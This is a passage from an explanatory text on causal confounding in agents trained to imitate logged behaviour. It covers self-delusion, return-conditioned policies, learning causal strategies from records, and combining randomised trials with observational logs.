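A history also contains the agent's own earlier actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains how a sequence model can wrongly treat these actions as evidence of something the demonstrator knew.

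## When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

Drivers slow down when the forecast warns of ice, even if they can't see any. Suppose an agent learns to drive from records that don't include the forecast. In those records, fast driving is good evidence that the road is free of ice. But if the agent itself drives fast, it may infer from its own speed that there is no ice, and keep going. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate *self-delusion*, in which an agent mistakenly treats its own choice of action as evidence about the world.

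An agent can make this error even if it predicts human drivers perfectly. Speed indicates a dry road when the driver has heard the forecast, but not when the agent is driving.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

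A model trained on this log learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Suppose the model then runs as an agent, picks a box at random, say box 1, and predicts what is inside. In the log, box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the expert opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

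P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

The term P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. The agent's choice can't depend on that, so the agent is equally likely to open box 1 wherever the prize is. The term then has the same value for both boxes and cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / ½ = ½.

Once the agent sees an outcome o, it does learn something. The two calculations, up to a constant, are

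- for an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- for the agent's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The agent should therefore drop P(a | θ) for every action it chose itself and keep P(o | θ, a), so that it learns from what its actions lead to but not from the fact that it chose them.

The same error can occur at the refund desk if the log lacks the mood column. An agent that copies the staff gives refunds at random, then treats each refunded customer as probably angry. It underestimates how many of them will stay, and it may write its next reply to a calm customer as if they were angry.

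### Why losing doesn't help

Ortega and colleagues also tested a longer task, a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. One of five arms pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers ran a model of this expert for 20 rounds without telling it which arm was best.

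When the model treated its past choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. In one of these, it chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When the model treated its past choices as interventions, it tried several arms and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs.

The probabilities explain why the deluded model kept picking an arm after losing. The expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if it is the best one (60% compared with 10%). So each time the model picks an arm, it multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any given rival, is the best by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, because the chance of losing is 25% on the best arm and 75% on any other. Picking an arm and losing therefore doubles the odds in its favour, when it should cut them to a third.

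The printed runs are illustrations, not measurements. A model of this expert should never have more than a 60% chance of picking any one arm, so picking the same arm 19 times out of 20 would be very unlikely in the setup as described.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tested a similar bandit much more thoroughly. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how reliable the feedback was, and ran each combination 100 times for 2,000 rounds. An agent that dropped P(a | θ) for its own choices matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. An agent that kept the term matched the expert under some combinations, but under others it kept repeating its first, random choice and so was right only one time in five. A slight change in the expert's error rate or the feedback's reliability could make it fail.

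A calculation for Ortega and colleagues' bandit shows that the change is so abrupt because the outcome depends on whether the agent's own choices or the payouts shift its beliefs more. Once the deluded agent is sure of a wrong arm, its choices add an average of about 0.90 per round to the log-odds of that arm against the best one. The payouts subtract only about 0.38, so the agent becomes ever more certain. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, the payouts would subtract about 1.85, and the agent would eventually find the best arm.

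Swamy and colleagues also found that the deluded agent succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the calculation, because an erratic expert's choices are weaker evidence. An expert who never makes mistakes is the most dangerous to copy, because a single choice is enough to make the agent certain, as with the boxes.

### When the error does no harm

If the agent can see everything that the expert's choices depended on, its own actions add no false evidence. For example, if an agent at a refund desk can see a column recording each customer's mood, it already knows whether the customer is angry, so giving a refund can't change its estimate of the customer's mood.

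Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, although they were studying something else. They trained a small language model to copy a standard bandit algorithm from 32,000 recorded runs, and the model did about as well as the algorithm. The algorithm chooses arms using only the results so far, all of which were in the log, so it had no hidden knowledge that the model could get wrong.

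Self-delusion also matters little if observations soon reveal the hidden context. An agent that feels the wheels slip will no longer infer a dry road from its speed. Vuorio and colleagues expect the error to be large when the expert acts consistently but outcomes are noisy, or when the hidden context always affects the expert's behaviour but only sometimes affects what the agent sees. Icy roads fit the second case, because a forecast can slow a driver for the whole journey while the ice covers only a few bends.

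### Asking the expert about the agent's own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that they call *counterfactual teaching*. It requires an expert who is available during training:

1. The trainer picks a hidden context, such as the location of the prize, and tells the expert but not the agent.
2. The agent predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action from the predicted probabilities.
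3. The expert reveals what they would have done in the agent's position. Training penalises the agent by −log of the probability it gave to that action.
4. The agent's action takes effect, not the expert's. The agent predicts what it will observe, and training penalises it in the same way according to what actually happens.
5. The agent continues from there, and the process repeats.

The past actions in this training data are the agent's own, so they contain no information about the hidden context, and the agent can't learn to use them as evidence. In the box example, it would find a frog half the time and learn to predict a frog with that probability. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough agent ends up choosing actions according to P(next action | do(past actions), observations).

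The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations that a learner reaches. DAgger is meant to stop small errors from compounding, so it becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert knows something the learner can't observe, the learner needs the labels however well it predicts the expert.

A fixed log can't replace the expert. Suppose a logged expert opened box 2 and found the prize, but the agent picks box 1. The log doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. The trainer could switch to a trajectory in which the expert opened box 1, but the expert opened it because the prize was there. Every such trajectory ends with a prize, so the agent would never find a frog even if the log were infinitely long.

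Vuorio and colleagues show that a log can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden context must stay fixed within each trajectory, and each trajectory must include every action in every situation infinitely often. An analyst can then treat each trajectory as a separate world and work out how that world responds to actions and what the expert does in it. The agent compares its own observations with these worlds and copies what the expert does in the ones that match. The five-armed bandit could meet these conditions, because the expert picks each arm some of the time, but the boxes could not.

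Real logs are finite, so Vuorio and colleagues' practical method lets the agent explore the environment to learn how the hidden context affects outcomes. The method doesn't need an expert's labels, but the agent still has to act during training. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this line of work to contexts that change during a trajectory and that the expert only partly knows.

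### Mistaking luck for skill

Another way to turn a predictive model into an agent is to train a *return-conditioned policy*, which learns to predict which action people took, given the situation and the total reward, or *return*, that followed. The developer then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the policy predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, from 2021.

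The resulting policy follows the same formula as filtered behaviour cloning, with the requested return in place of success, and lucky outcomes mislead it in the same way. Ortega and colleagues explain this as another form of self-delusion. The developer acts by choosing a high return, but the model treats that choice as evidence that the hidden circumstances are favourable.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives two simple gambles that show the problem. In the first, which resembles the earlier voucher example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. An agent asked for a return of 1 always takes the risky action, but asking for 0.9 would solve this.

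In the second gamble, no requested return makes the agent reliably choose the good action. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The good action pays 1 with a 90% chance and the bad one with a 10% chance, but people took the good action only 10% of the time. Successes with the good action therefore make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all trajectories, and successes with the bad action make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. An agent asked for a return of 1 picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. More data would not change this. A method that averages the results of each action, as fitted Q evaluation does, would easily find the better one.

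Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound for returns that the log contains:

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the smallest share, across starting situations, of logged trajectories that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If an action always has the same result in a given situation, ε is zero and the agent achieves the return the developer asks for. According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), most standard tests for offline reinforcement learning use environments like this, which hides the problem.

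Their own remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar trajectories. One network sorts trajectories into groups according to how the agent behaved. Training penalises it if the groups help a second network to predict the environment's random moves, so the groups can't separate lucky trajectories from unlucky ones. The agent then learns to act on the average return of each group. Paster and colleagues compared this with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-learning, on a gamble and two games of chance. The best possible average score is 1:

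| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Averaging removes luck but not confounding. An agent trained on the refund log without the mood column would still never give refunds when asked for the higher average.

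### Planning for someone else's mistakes

The hidden factor can also be the skill of the person in the log. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Choosing a heart first wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they must then choose two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Two-thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner does so just as often. Yet if the model started with a diamond, it would always win, because it would copy the winners who went on to choose two more. It usually passes up the best opening because most of the players it learned from chose badly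 afterwards. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, retrain it on those, and repeat. The game's rules give the following results:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked to win | 33% | 67% |
| Retrained once | 50% | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 67% | 83% |
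| Retrained three times | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy if the only reward is success or failure at the end, the agent sees the full situation, and the original players tried every action at least some of the time. The process needs new games after every round, unlike a single round of filtering on a fixed log.

A test of the idea used games of noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. When the model was asked to win, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second.

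Another experiment tested whether retraining also corrects delusions about hidden facts. Experts opened a padlock with 15 switches, five of which had a new secret setting in every game. The experts knew the code, so a model trained on their games learned that the lock opens once someone has flipped switches that look right. It then wrongly expected its own guesses to work. Retraining the model on its own attempts, labelled with their real results, reduced a measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of opening the lock from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned that its guesses often fail, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

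### Do language models still do this?

Language models generate text one piece at a time and take their own earlier words as input. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may then treat its guess as a fact.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested something close to this by asking models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asking again with the first answer either shown or hidden. They often added advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer.

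Some of this may be a harmless preference for consistency. But seeing its own answer also made the model more confident, even though that answer added no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, so a general reluctance to change answers doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

Past mistakes can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each new answer only on whether it correctly updated the previous total, so an old error did not make the next answer wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the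 models were at the hundredth turn.

In ordinary text, a page of wrong sums is evidence that the writer is bad at arithmetic, so more wrong sums are likely to follow. A model that continues the page this way makes a mistake like the one in the card game, because it treats the earlier answers as evidence of how skilled it will be. Larger models did better with long histories, but those with over 200 billion parameters still got worse as the share of errors in the history grew. The difficulty of the task seems to matter too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from one of the same families reliably kept count when they only had to add one each time.

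Versions of the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models aim for success instead of a likely continuation. But these models also don't see their earlier reasoning, and hiding the history from ordinary models helped too, so the training may not be the only cause. Such training also doesn't remove every form of the error, since o1-preview is a reasoning model and still favoured its own answers.

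Schmied and colleagues measured the effect of training more directly. They gave Gemma 2 models a bandit with ten arms and a made-up history in which one arm appeared many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm up to 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The figure for the 27-billion-parameter model was 14%, though that model tended to stick with the best arm it had tried and ignore the rest. They then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and the rewards that followed. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the training cut its choices of the most frequent arm from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions, the bias remained strong.

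Training a model on its own outputs helps only if the data also record what happened. The padlock model improved because the researchers labelled its failed attempts as failures. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers add a model's text to its training data as though people had written it, the model will learn its own guesses as facts.

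## Learning about causes from records of other people's experiments

Self-delusion occurs when the people in a log knew something that the agent can't see. But logs can also record people who, like the agent, didn't know the answer and tried things until they found it. For example, a technician might swap one cable at a time until the printer works. An agent that reads this record learns passively, because it chose none of the actions, but the record still contains interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper.

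What an agent can learn about effects from a log depends on how the actions were chosen, whether or not the agent chose them. If refunds were decided by coin toss for a month, an agent that only read the records could learn as much about the effects of refunds as one that had made the decisions.

An accident can serve as an experiment. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, gives the example of a broom that falls against a light switch. Someone who sees the light come on can infer that pressing the switch would work too, without having seen anyone press it. Lansdell tested this in a simulated room where one of three buttons opened a door. An agent watched an object bounce between the buttons for 20 steps, then had 10 steps to get out, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 practice rounds, it usually went to the right button without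 copying the object's path. But it learned to do this by acting and earning rewards, so the test doesn't show that an agent can learn it from a log alone.

### Imitating an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues removed the practice. Their agent learned only by behaviour cloning, from the records of a program that experimented and then used the results. Each episode had a new system of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others, and two phases:

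1. For five steps, the program set one variable at a time to −4 or 4 and saw how the others responded.
2. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set.

D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on E in the tests. The agent therefore had to discover a connection it had never seen and then use it. Each variable had its own input and its own actions, so the agent's design did not include the assumption that D and E would behave like the other variables.

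The agent earned close to the maximum reward on the new systems. Simpler rules can also earn a good reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them:

- repeat whichever action gave the goal variable its highest value
- set the variable that changed the goal variable most, in the opposite direction if the change was negative
- set the variable most strongly related to the goal variable in a simple regression
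- do the same in a regression that controls for the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the best possible ones more often than they matched any of these rules. In another test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to test each of those five once and leave the rest alone, even for combinations absent from the training data.

Agents that could only watch a new system did much worse. Imitation had taught the agent how to find out what affects what, but the agent still had to run its own experiments to learn about each system.

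The agent needed varied training data. The original data covered 1,277 patterns of connections between the variables. With 428 patterns the agent did worse on new systems, and with 195 it did poorly. This may help explain why behaviour cloning failed in an earlier test in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), where agents had to work out which objects switch on a machine. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents trained by cloning or by reinforcement learning could learn the rules they saw in training but not new ones.

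### Explanations in the data

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determines the reward, but the player isn't told which. The player earns the reward by picking the object that is unique in that feature. In the first three trials, the player has a wand that can change an object's colour, shape or texture. If the player makes an object the only square one and earns a reward for picking it, shape is the feature that matters. The final trial has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

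Here the agent saw only pixels, and it learned much better if training also required it to predict written explanations of each result. Explanations helped even when the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so the data could not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

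An explanation in a log can therefore supply information that the actions and outcomes lack. But the agents followed whichever explanation they had learned, and the data fitted every explanation equally well. If the refund staff had written "refunds put customers off" beside each case, an agent could have learned that as easily as the truth.

The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The researchers described the game in words and gave the model four complete example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model then had to play a game in which the third feature mattered. It succeeded when the examples included both explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and either alone helped somewhat. With neither, it did fairly well on the two familiar features but did not generalise to the new one.

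The result also depended on how the player in the examples experimented. In the main test, the player always tried colour, then shape, then texture. The model did worse when the player stopped experimenting after finding the right feature, and much worse if texture was the new feature. In that case, the examples never showed an experiment on texture, or more than one failed experiment in a game. Ordinary logs probably have the same gap, because people usually stop looking once they find something that works.

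### What the demonstrator must not know

The program in the five-variable test did not know how the variables were connected when it began. It started with a random variable, took the others in order, and chose between −4 and 4 at random. If θ stands for the true connections and h for everything recorded so far in the episode, then

P(action | θ, h) = P(action | h).

The program's choices therefore give the agent no information about θ beyond what it can already see, so self-delusion does not arise. The final action depends on the connections, but only through results that are also in the record. By contrast, the expert in the prize-and-frog example knew where the prize was and had no need to experiment, so its log contained no experiments to imitate. Lampinen and colleagues present their work as a complement to that of Ortega and colleagues, whose remedy requires an expert during training.

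The design includes other favourable assumptions. The agent can experiment before it has to perform, and bad experiments carry no penalty. A doctor could not try every drug on a patient before choosing one, and few medical records would show this kind of experimentation. The systems are also small and contain no feedback loops.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving skilled demonstrators less information. Human operators guided a robot arm to insert square and star-shaped pegs into matching holes while noise or a mask obscured their camera view. The robot then learned from the same demonstrations with the clear view restored. The table gives success rates, including the robot's on two shapes not in the training data.

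| Operators' view | Operators | Robot, plus-shaped peg | Robot, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Some noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| More noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Operators who could see the hole put the peg straight in, while those who couldn't had to find it by touch, a method the robot could also use on other shapes. The extra length of the demonstrations by operators who couldn't see doesn't explain the benefit. In a similar test with maze games, an agent still failed to generalise when it was trained on more than twice as many ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps.

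Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the copying agent falls short of the best policy on new tasks. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator's decisions depend on information about the particular task, and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term grows if the demonstrator performs badly, which is consistent with the poor results with heavy noise.

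A developer can use this method only when collecting new demonstrations. The people in an existing log have already acted on everything they knew.

### Experiments mixed with ordinary records

A real log probably contains a few experiments among many ordinary decisions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied what a language model does when these two kinds of evidence conflict. Xun trained small models from scratch on invented worlds described in numbers. In the test worlds, a hidden factor made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X actually raised Y. The model read a few records from a world and predicted Y for several values of X set from outside.

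At first, the records were all observational. Increasing the share of training examples about interventions from none to all more than doubled the size of the predicted effect, but its sign was still wrong. The models had learned from the interventions that X has a strong effect, but they inferred its direction from the correlation in those records.

Xun then trained models only on questions about interventions and varied the records they read. The results for 50 worlds were:

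| Records the model read | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Because of chance variation in the records, even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong in about four or five of the 50 worlds, so the four errors in the bottom row are no more than expected. Giving the model in the middle row twice as many experiments didn't help, but deleting the observations let it get the direction right in seven of nine worlds without retraining. The model had therefore learned to use experimental results, but stopped using them when observations were also present. Xun explains that following the correlation was a sensible habit because it gave the right answer to most training questions.

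The 41 correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because every true effect in these worlds was positive and a model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50. When Xun tested the models on textbook problems with effects in both directions, they nearly always predicted an increase. Xun then retrained them on worlds where the effect could go either way. In new worlds of that kind, the model that read only experiments recovered about 74% of the true effect, while the model that also read observations recovered none of it. This is better evidence that the observations interfere. On the textbook problems, the retrained models were still biased towards positive effects.

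A larger version, with 0.93 billion parameters, still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed records, compared with 3 of 50 with experiments alone. These models are tiny by current standards and take only numbers as input, so large language models may behave differently. Even so, a company that had made decisions by coin toss for a month would be wise to mark those records or keep them separate from a year of ordinary decisions, because a model may not tell them apart.

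### Remembering causes and working them out

A language model's training text also contains many claims about causes. If the model correctly answers that smoking causes cancer, it may be repeating what people wrote rather than reasoning from the data in the question.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tried to separate the two by replacing words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂. They used CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that supply all the probabilities needed for the answer. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nine larger models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average. On questions that already used made-up words, the small models' accuracy barely fell.

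Accuracy on questions about plain correlations did not fall either, which Yu and Zhou take as a sign that the new wording was not harder in general. But the small models were already at 51% on those questions, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. Accuracy fell by more on two tests of everyday reasoning, by 27 and 11 points for the small models. The procedure replaced every noun in those tests, which may have removed facts needed for the answer. The larger models also had to reply with the answer alone. The test therefore shows that familiar words help models answer quickly, but not how well a model would do if it could work through the calculation first.

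Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether language models can draw causal diagrams. Given only the name and variables of a well-known diagram called Asia, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow, which suggests that it had memorised the diagram. On a scale where 1 means that every arrow is right, a method based on a language model scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a diagram of Alzheimer's disease published after the model's training data ended. Some of this drop may instead come from the new diagram itself, because the five experts behind it disagreed substantially. Combining the model's suggestions with a statistical method that uses data raised the score on the new diagram to 0.67.

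*METER* (2026) removed questions that models could answer without reading the accompanying text. On the remaining questions, irrelevant details easily distracted the models, and their answers often did not follow from the text. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a more specific weakness. Language models reliably recognise when any one of several objects is enough to switch on a machine, but fail when two are needed together, a mistake adults also tend to make.

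Memorized facts can still help an agent that learns from a log, because they come from outside the log. A model trained on reports of clinical trials may correctly predict that a drug works even if it appears not to in a hospital's records. But the model's training text can't have covered how one company's customers respond to refunds.

### What a capable agent must contain

Two theorems approach the question from the other end, by asking what an agent must have learned if it already performs well.

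Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of connected variables. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent chooses nearly optimally after every such change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The closer its choices are to optimal, the more accurate the model.

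The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to put extra staff on the refund desk, and scores a point for extra staff on a busy day or normal staff on a quiet one. An examiner wants to know the probability q of a busy day if the company announces a price rise. The examiner tells the agent that, with probability p, someone will close the phone lines, which guarantees a quiet day, and that otherwise the company will announce the price rise. The chance of a busy day is then (1 − p) × q, and the best choice changes when this equals one half. If the agent switches to normal staff at p = 0.375, the examiner can calculate from the agent's decisions alone that q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. By asking enough questions of this kind, the examiner can work out how all the relevant variables are connected.

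Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that take many actions and pursue many goals in one environment. Here the examiner offers a choice between two goals, such as making an action succeed more than 60 times in 100 tries or at most 60 times. A capable agent's choice shows roughly whether the action succeeds more than 60% of the time. If P is the true probability that an action in a given situation leads to a given next situation, and P̂ is the examiner's estimate, then

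|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, δ is 10% and n is 101, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points. The bound is less informative about rare events, so a fairly capable agent may have learned little about them.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a model of how much its actions change outcomes. To decide whether to give a refund, it only needs to know that refunds help, not whether they add one point or thirty.

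Succeeding at new goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose two variables always change together. An agent can plan well if it knows how its actions affect the pair, even if it doesn't know which variable affects the other. But if someone else takes control of one of them, the agent will need to know which affects which.

Both theorems assume an agent that performs well across many changes or goals, and show what its behaviour must encode. They don't show that training on a log will produce such an agent, and an agent that merely copies the refund staff might not meet that condition. Richens and Everitt state that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify.

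The conditions also exclude many ordinary logs. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, so it doesn't cover a refund desk where moods aren't recorded. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions, and recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But those agents learned from records of randomly chosen actions, which contain no confounding.

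The theorems make the earlier problem more serious for ordinary logs. No agent trained only on the log that the two refund companies share could do well at both, so that log can't guarantee the kind of ability that the theorems assume.

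## Adding some randomised or interactive data to the log

The two refund companies have identical logs, but a small experiment would tell them apart. Suppose the company whose refunds help picks 200 customers and assigns them at random, 100 to get a refund and 100 to get none. On average, 70 of the first group will stay and 60 of the second. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 6.7 percentage points.

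The true effect of +10 points is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the trial has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. It has about a 90% chance of showing that the log's estimate without the mood column is wrong. That estimate is −14 points, with a standard error of 3, so it will differ from the trial's estimate by 24 points on average, and the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points.

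The company would need about 700 customers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect itself. Even modest trials are rare in some fields. According to *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, randomised trials have evaluated fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States.

### Random choices inside the log

A company can also randomise a small share of its ordinary decisions:

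1. For 90% of customers, the staff decide as usual.
2. For the other 10%, chosen at random, a coin toss decides.
3. The log marks the cases that the coin decided.
4. The analyst compares refunds with refusals among those cases only.

Every 2,000 customers then include a randomised trial of 200. Without the marks, the coin tosses would only move the log's estimate from −14 points to about −12.

If a program makes all the decisions, they can depend only on its inputs, and the log can record those inputs and the probability of each action. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) treats such a log as equivalent to a trial. If the program refused refunds to a random 5% of customers and gave them to the rest, the company would lose five customers in every 1,000. Each action would have a probability of at least 5%, so no case would get an inverse-probability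 weight above 20.

Random choices fix confounding and missing overlap, but only for actions that the company is willing to randomise. A carmaker can't randomise whether a car brakes, for example. Long sequences also remain difficult. If the company randomises 10% of replies, 88% of 20-message conversations will contain at least one random reply, but very few will follow a new policy from start to finish. The company can learn the effect of changing one reply when staff handle the rest.

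An agent could also request an experiment when its log isn't enough. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks a language agent's proposed actions against a causal diagram. If the log is enough to identify an action's effect, the program allows the action only when the lower confidence limit on its benefit is at least zero. If the log isn't enough, the program calls for an experiment when the action uses few resources and is reversible, and otherwise does nothing.

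In 1,890 simulated cases, it never allowed a harmful action. When hidden factors reversed the apparent effects, it still achieved 81% of the best possible score. But Rovai gave it two things that an agent at a real company wouldn't be guaranteed: a correct diagram showing where hidden factors were present, and a perfectly randomised experiment whenever it asked for one and the case allowed it.

### Averaging a trial with a log

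A small trial is noisy and a large log may be biased, so an analyst might take a weighted average:

combined estimate = (1 − λ) × trial estimate + λ × log estimate.

If the two are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

λ = V(trial) / [V(trial) + V(log) + bias²],

where V is the variance. At the refund desk this is 45/(45 + 9 + 576), or 7%, and the typical error falls only from 6.7 points to 6.5. If the log's bias were 3 points instead of 24, the best weight would be 71% and the error would fall to 3.6 points. The analyst doesn't know the bias, however, and has to judge it from the same small trial.

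Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, choose the weight by splitting the trial into five parts. For each possible weight, they fit a model to the log and four of the parts, then check its estimated effect against the fifth. They tried this on Dehejia and Wahba's men. To measure the errors against a known answer, they also simulated data resembling the experiment and the surveys. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) in those simulations, in dollars:

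| Adjusting for | Trial alone | Trial and PSID | Trial and CPS | PSID controls only | CPS controls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 648 | 652 | 655 | 17,018 | 10,282 |
| 1975 earnings | 646 | 748 | 768 | 2,470 | 1,880 |
| Everything on record | 647 | 734 | 617 | 1,944 | 797 |

The method protected the estimate from the surveys' very large errors, but it did better than using the trial alone in only one of six cases, by 5%.

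Yang and colleagues also prove a limit for the simplest case, with no recorded features. Suppose a method's average squared error stays within a constant multiple of 1/N however biased the log is, where N is the number of people in the trial. Then that error can't shrink faster than 1/N, even if the log is unbiased and endlessly long. This is because the trial data aren't enough to distinguish an unbiased log from one with a bias of about 1/√N, so a method that guards against bias can't rely fully on either.

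### Using a trial to correct the log

Instead of averaging, an analyst can estimate the log's hidden bias and remove it. *Data fusion methods for the heterogeneity of treatment effect and confounding function* (2020) points out that observational data contain no information about this bias, so the correction has to come from the trial. Kallus and colleagues do it in four steps, which at the refund desk would be:

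1. Use the log to estimate the apparent effect of a refund, ω(x), for each kind of customer x.
2. In the trial, multiply the outcome of each refunded customer by 2 and that of each refused customer by −2, since each had a 50% chance of a refund. These numbers average out to the true effect.
3. Fit a simple function of x, such as a straight line, to the differences between these numbers and ω(x).
4. Add that function to ω(x) for everyone in the log.

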